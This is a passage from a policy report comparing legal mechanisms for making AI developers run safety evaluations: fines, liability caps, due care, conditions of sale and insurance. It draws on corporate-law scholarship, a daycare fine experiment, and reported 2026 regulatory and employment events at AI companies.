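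5. **An insurer's requirement.** Every developer must hold a $1 billion policy that pays victims without a lawsuit. The insurer expects to pay out $100 million on an unevaluated model and $40 million on an evaluated one, and sets its premiums to match.

Every version involves the same evaluation, and a developer that skips it always saves $40 million and loses $60 million. The duty with a fine reads like an order and the condition of sale reads like an incentive, but a developer that looked only at its own payoffs couldn't tell them apart.

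The liability cap is a safe harbour, which leaves the developer a lawful choice between undergoing the evaluation and facing unlimited liability. The cap can backfire if the evaluation doesn't reduce risk. Suppose the approved evaluation costs $1 million and leaves the chance of an accident at 10 per cent. The cap still cuts the developer's expected liability from $75 million to $37.5 million, so the developer pays for the evaluation, and victims end up worse off than with no cap.

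A safe harbour is therefore only as good as the practices that qualify for it, and somebody has to choose them. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) would give part of that choice to the people an AI agent affects. They contribute money for or against letting the agent run, and a formula gives more weight to many small contributions than to one large one. Five supporters who give 4 each outweigh a single objector who gives 36. If the supporters win, the agent's chips receive a licence for a limited amount of computing power, and the company's liability is capped while it stays within the authorized limits. Without the cap, few companies would accept outside control. For catastrophic and irreversible harm, Chandra and colleagues think a separately certified safety limit must take priority over the contributions.

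### Is a fine only a price?

The five rules produce the same behaviour only if companies respond only to the amounts of money involved. Suppose a rival is about to release its own model, so the delay would cost the developer $80 million instead of $40 million. Skipping the evaluation would then save more than it costs under all five rules. Under the first rule, the developer would gain $20 million by breaking the law.

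The legal scholars Easterbrook and Fischel (1982) wrote in *Antitrust Suits by Targets of Tender Offers* that managers "should violate the rules when it is profitable to do so". They made an exception for acts that are wrong in themselves, such as violence. For other rules, they took the penalty as a measure of how much the legislature wants companies to sacrifice to obey.

This reasoning gives a defensible answer in the example only because the average fine happens to equal the harm. The evaluation would cost $80 million and prevent $60 million of expected harm, so skipping it is cheaper for society as well as for the developer. But if the yearly audit in Illinois costs more than the maximum first penalty of $1 million, Easterbrook and Fischel's manager would skip it, however much harm it might have prevented. Easterbrook and Fischel could reply that Illinois should raise the penalty, but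 legislators who expect companies to obey don't usually set penalties as if they were selling permits.

Williams (1998), in *Corporate Compliance with the Law in the Era of Efficiency*, rejected this idea of law as a price. In Williams's view, a legislature that forbids something has decided how companies should behave, and a company that pays the penalty has still broken the law. *The Limits of Economism in Controlling Harmful Corporate Conduct* also objects that if officials judged a company only by its net balance of benefits and harms, the mixture of good and bad acts behind the total wouldn't matter. The article concedes that prosecutors seldom have the resources or the political support to prove complicated corporate crimes, which is one attraction of charging for harm instead.

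Milton Friedman's 1970 essay is the classic defence of profit as a company's purpose, but even he did not go as far as Easterbrook and Fischel. Raz points out in *The Legal Primacy Norm* that Friedman told executives to make money "while conforming to the basic rules of the society", and that later scholars mostly discussed the part about money.

### What directors may not choose

Company law is mostly consistent with Williams's view. About half of the companies listed on American stock exchanges are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts have held that directors may not run a company illegally, even if they believe doing so will be profitable. In a case that followed an explosion at a Massey Energy coal mine that killed 29 miners, the judge wrote that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers". Shareholders had alleged that the board knowingly tolerated safety violations.

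Directors who knowingly break the law also lose their usual protections. Courts normally refuse to second-guess an honest business decision, and a company's charter can excuse its directors from paying damages for carelessness. Pace (2020) explains in *Rogue Corporations* that neither protection covers a knowing violation of law, even if the violation made money.

Because of this, wording a rule as a sanction rather than a price, to use Cooter's distinction, has a practical effect even when the company pays the same amount. Suppose Illinois had charged developers a $1 million fee for permission to skip the audit. A board could lawfully pay it as an ordinary business decision. But Illinois made the audit compulsory and the $1 million a penalty, so a Delaware board that deliberately skipped the audit would breach its duty, and shareholders could sue its members personally.

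However, the duty has large gaps. It applies most clearly when a board knowingly breaks the law. Directors must also try in good faith to monitor whether employees obey the law, but suing them for failing to do so relies on what a Delaware court called "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

Shareholders are also poorly suited to enforce the duty, because they can profit from violations. A developer that saves $80 million by risking an average fine of $60 million makes its shareholders richer on average. Pollman (2018) argues in *Corporate Disobedience* that directors' duties have largely failed to restrain unlawful conduct because society has an interest in obedience, but the right to sue belongs to people who benefit from profit. Pollman also notes that some companies that broke or stretched the law, such as Uber, helped to change outdated rules.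 Pace objects to the duty for a different reason, doubting that shareholders should automatically be able to sue over a violation that harmed someone else and not the company.

Pace adds that nobody has settled which laws directors must obey to meet their duty to a Delaware company. For example, it is unclear whether Google's directors would breach that duty by telling staff to evade Chinese censorship rules. The case law sets no clear limit, so it is also uncertain whether directors who ignored the EU's AI Act would be liable to their American shareholders. Breaking a voluntary pledge such as the White House Accord would not in itself violate the duty, because the pledge is not a law.

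A company can also incorporate somewhere more lenient. *Havens for Corporate Lawbreaking* (2026) describes how Nevada and the Cayman Islands have weakened these duties to attract business. Neither lets shareholders sue directors for failing to watch for lawbreaking. Nevada also makes deliberate violations hard to prove by letting public companies refuse shareholders' requests to inspect their records. In Delaware, shareholders obtained 660,000 pages of Boeing's internal documents before suing its directors over the 737 MAX crashes. Twitter moved from Delaware to Nevada in 2023, when it became X. Safety laws still apply wherever a company operates, but moving puts its directors at less risk if they ignore those laws.

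### The parents who paid to be late

*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) suggests that a fine can weaken a rule even when nobody intends it as a price. The experiment covered ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four o'clock, and when a parent was late, a teacher had to wait with the child. From the fifth week, six centres chosen at random charged 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more. They dropped the fine at the start of week 17.

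| Average late arrivals per centre each week | Weeks 1–4, no fine | Weeks 5–16, fine at six centres | Weeks 17–20, no fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres that introduced the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres that never did | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled under the fine and stayed high after the centres removed it. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and say they can't tell from their data which is right. One is that parents had not known what would happen if they were often late, and for all they knew, the centre might expel their child. Once they saw the fine, they concluded that nothing worse was coming, and they still believed this after it ended. The other is that parents had felt guilty about imposing on a teacher's kindness, but saw the fine as a price for extra child care, which they felt free to buy.

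The fine was small compared with a babysitter's pay of 15 to 20 shekels an hour or a parking ticket of 75. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness. Their result may also be unusual. In later online surveys, people who imagined themselves as the parents said they would be late less often if there was a fine, and as often as before once it was removed. Surveys can't show what parents would actually do, but these results are a reason not to base a theory of regulation on one study of ten day-care centres.

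The information explanation applies better to AI developers than the guilt explanation does. A developer that skips an audit today doesn't know whether the government will ignore it or pass a much harsher law. A published penalty of $1 million could reassure it that the punishment is limited, as the fine reassured the parents. Legislators can reduce this risk by making penalties rise for repeated violations, as Illinois does, and by keeping the power to stop a release. Guilt may still matter to a developer's employees, even though the company itself has no feelings.

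Small rewards can have a similar effect. In a related experiment, Gneezy and Rustichini paid people a flat fee to answer 50 questions from an intelligence test. People promised an extra tenth of a shekel for each correct answer did worse than those promised nothing extra. A token bonus for reporting safety problems might therefore work less well than asking staff to report them without one.

### How a voluntary promise becomes enforceable

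A developer can turn its own promise into something close to a legal duty by advertising it. American law forbids deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices. If a developer falsely tells customers that outsiders evaluate every model, that claim can be illegal even if no law requires outside evaluation.

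The commission usually first obtains an order telling the company to stop, and it can then seek heavy fines if the company disobeys. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 after the commission accused it of breaking its privacy promises to users. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the order.

The commission is now using its powers on AI developers. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Subpoenas gather evidence and don't show that either company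 deceived anyone. But Anthropic has said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design, so a possible case already affects its payoffs.

Deception law requires companies to describe their conduct accurately, but it doesn't require them to behave well. Anthropic could drop its promise to pause, as it did in February 2026, because it announced the change. A company that promises nothing faces even less legal risk. Suppose a specific safety promise would win a developer $10 million of extra business but carried a 5 per cent chance of a $300 million penalty. The expected penalty would be $15 million, so the developer would be $5 million better off on average if it promised nothing, or said only that it took safety seriously. Stricter enforcement could therefore make promises more reliable but also rarer and vaguer. Illinois partly avoids this problem by making safety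 frameworks and audits compulsory.

Under American securities law, investors who buy shares in a public offering can sue the company over important false statements in its offering documents without proving that it meant to deceive them. Anthropic was preparing such an offering in November 2026. On 5 November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. METR also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. On 10 November, in an amended filing for the offering, Anthropic said that because of what it expected from future models, it had met its own safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The timing doesn't prove that securities law prompted the statement, but once a voluntary threshold appears in an offering document,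 misdescribing it can cost the company money.

### Who decides inside a company?

A company's managers, directors, investors and staff gain and lose different things from the same decision, although this report has so far treated each company as having one set of payoffs. *Taking Compliance Seriously* argues that policies aimed at companies' incentives overlook the managers who decide how much to spend on obeying the law.

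Suppose the $40 million evaluation would save a company $60 million in accident costs, spread evenly over the next six years. A long-term owner would pay for it. A chief executive who plans to sell all their shares after two years would see $40 million of costs and only $20 million of savings, so would rather skip it.

Investors could correct this by paying more for shares in careful companies, but they often can't tell which companies are careful. *Taking Compliance Seriously* finds that managers paid in shares prefer not to reveal what they spend on compliance, because investors might take heavy spending as a sign that the company is prone to misconduct. Directors are supposed to watch the managers, but many directors are now paid in shares too. *Short-Changing Compliance* (2018), an earlier version of the paper, proposed making it easier to hold directors liable for compliance failures.

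Penalizing only the managers would not solve the problem either. *Havens for Corporate Lawbreaking* quotes Judge Richard Posner's observation that shareholders who bear none of the cost of a manager's crimes have every reason to hire managers willing to commit them. Penalizing both the company and its managers gives shareholders a reason to choose careful managers and gives managers a reason to be careful even if they will soon leave.

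Anthropic's share offering will add investors who may care mainly about the share price. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' returns against the public interest. But under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, the same weakness Pollman identified in directors' other duties.

Staff often know more than anyone else about a model's dangers but have little power over its release. In November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Many of these employees own shares, so a delay would also cost them money.

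Speaking up can put an employee's job at risk. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a breach of trust over sensitive information. The researchers dispute this, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Korbak said the company had objected to the manner of communicating with METR, and that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI says the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The three researchers said they feared that the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Whichever account is right, that would matter to any agreement that relies on outside evaluators, since evaluators learn a lot from staff who talk to them freely.

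A prescribed practice can help careful people win arguments inside a company. Without a rule, a safety team that wants a month's delay for an evaluation has to convince executives that reducing the danger is worth $40 million. If the law requires the evaluation, the team only has to point out that skipping it would be illegal, and the company's lawyers and directors have personal reasons to agree. Under a fee, the team would still be arguing about money. The two-developer games left out this advantage of prescribing conduct because each developer was modeled as a single player.

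### What is left of the distinction?

The five rules in the example had identical payoffs because the evaluation worked as expected. The payoffs differ if the evaluation turns out to be useless and leaves the chance of an accident at 10 per cent, or if it works and a further $10 million of safety research would reduce the chance from 4 per cent to 2. The amounts below are in millions of dollars.

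| Rule | Cost of skipping a useful evaluation | Cost of skipping a useless evaluation | Reward for the further research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty with a fine | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Part of due care | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Condition of a liability cap | 60 | 37.5 | 7.5 |
| Condition of sale | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Insurer's requirement | 60 | 0 | 20 |

The fine and the condition of sale make developers spend $40 million on a useless evaluation, so officials who use them need to know in advance which practices work. Under the due-care rule, a court can decide this after an accident by asking whether the evaluation would have prevented it. An insurer can stop giving a discount for evaluations that don't reduce claims. Only the insurer makes it worthwhile for developers to spend $10 million on the further research, and only if it can verify that the research was done. But courts and insurers have no experience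 of AI catastrophes, so they may know no more than the officials about the worst dangers.

The rules also differ in what someone must observe to enforce them. Officials can check whether an evaluation took place before a model goes on sale, much as port inspectors could check a tanker's ballast tanks. The due-care rule and the liability cap apply only after an accident, which may be too late if the accident is a catastrophe. A duty backed by a fine can apply to models that a developer uses only internally, which a condition of sale doesn't cover.

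Victims have good reason to care which rule a legislature chooses, even where the developer has none. If an evaluated model causes the accident anyway, the victims bear the whole $1 billion loss under the fine, the due-care rule and the condition of sale, unless another law helps them. Under the liability cap, they bear at least half. The compulsory policy pays them in full, though commercial insurers would not cover the much larger losses of a catastrophe.

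For companies under a national law, the choice between prescribing conduct and changing incentives mostly determines who decides what counts as careful and who pays when that judgment is wrong. But developers can leave a pact that isn't backed by law, and states can leave a treaty that commits them to pass such laws, so Barrett's original warning still applies to both kinds of agreement.
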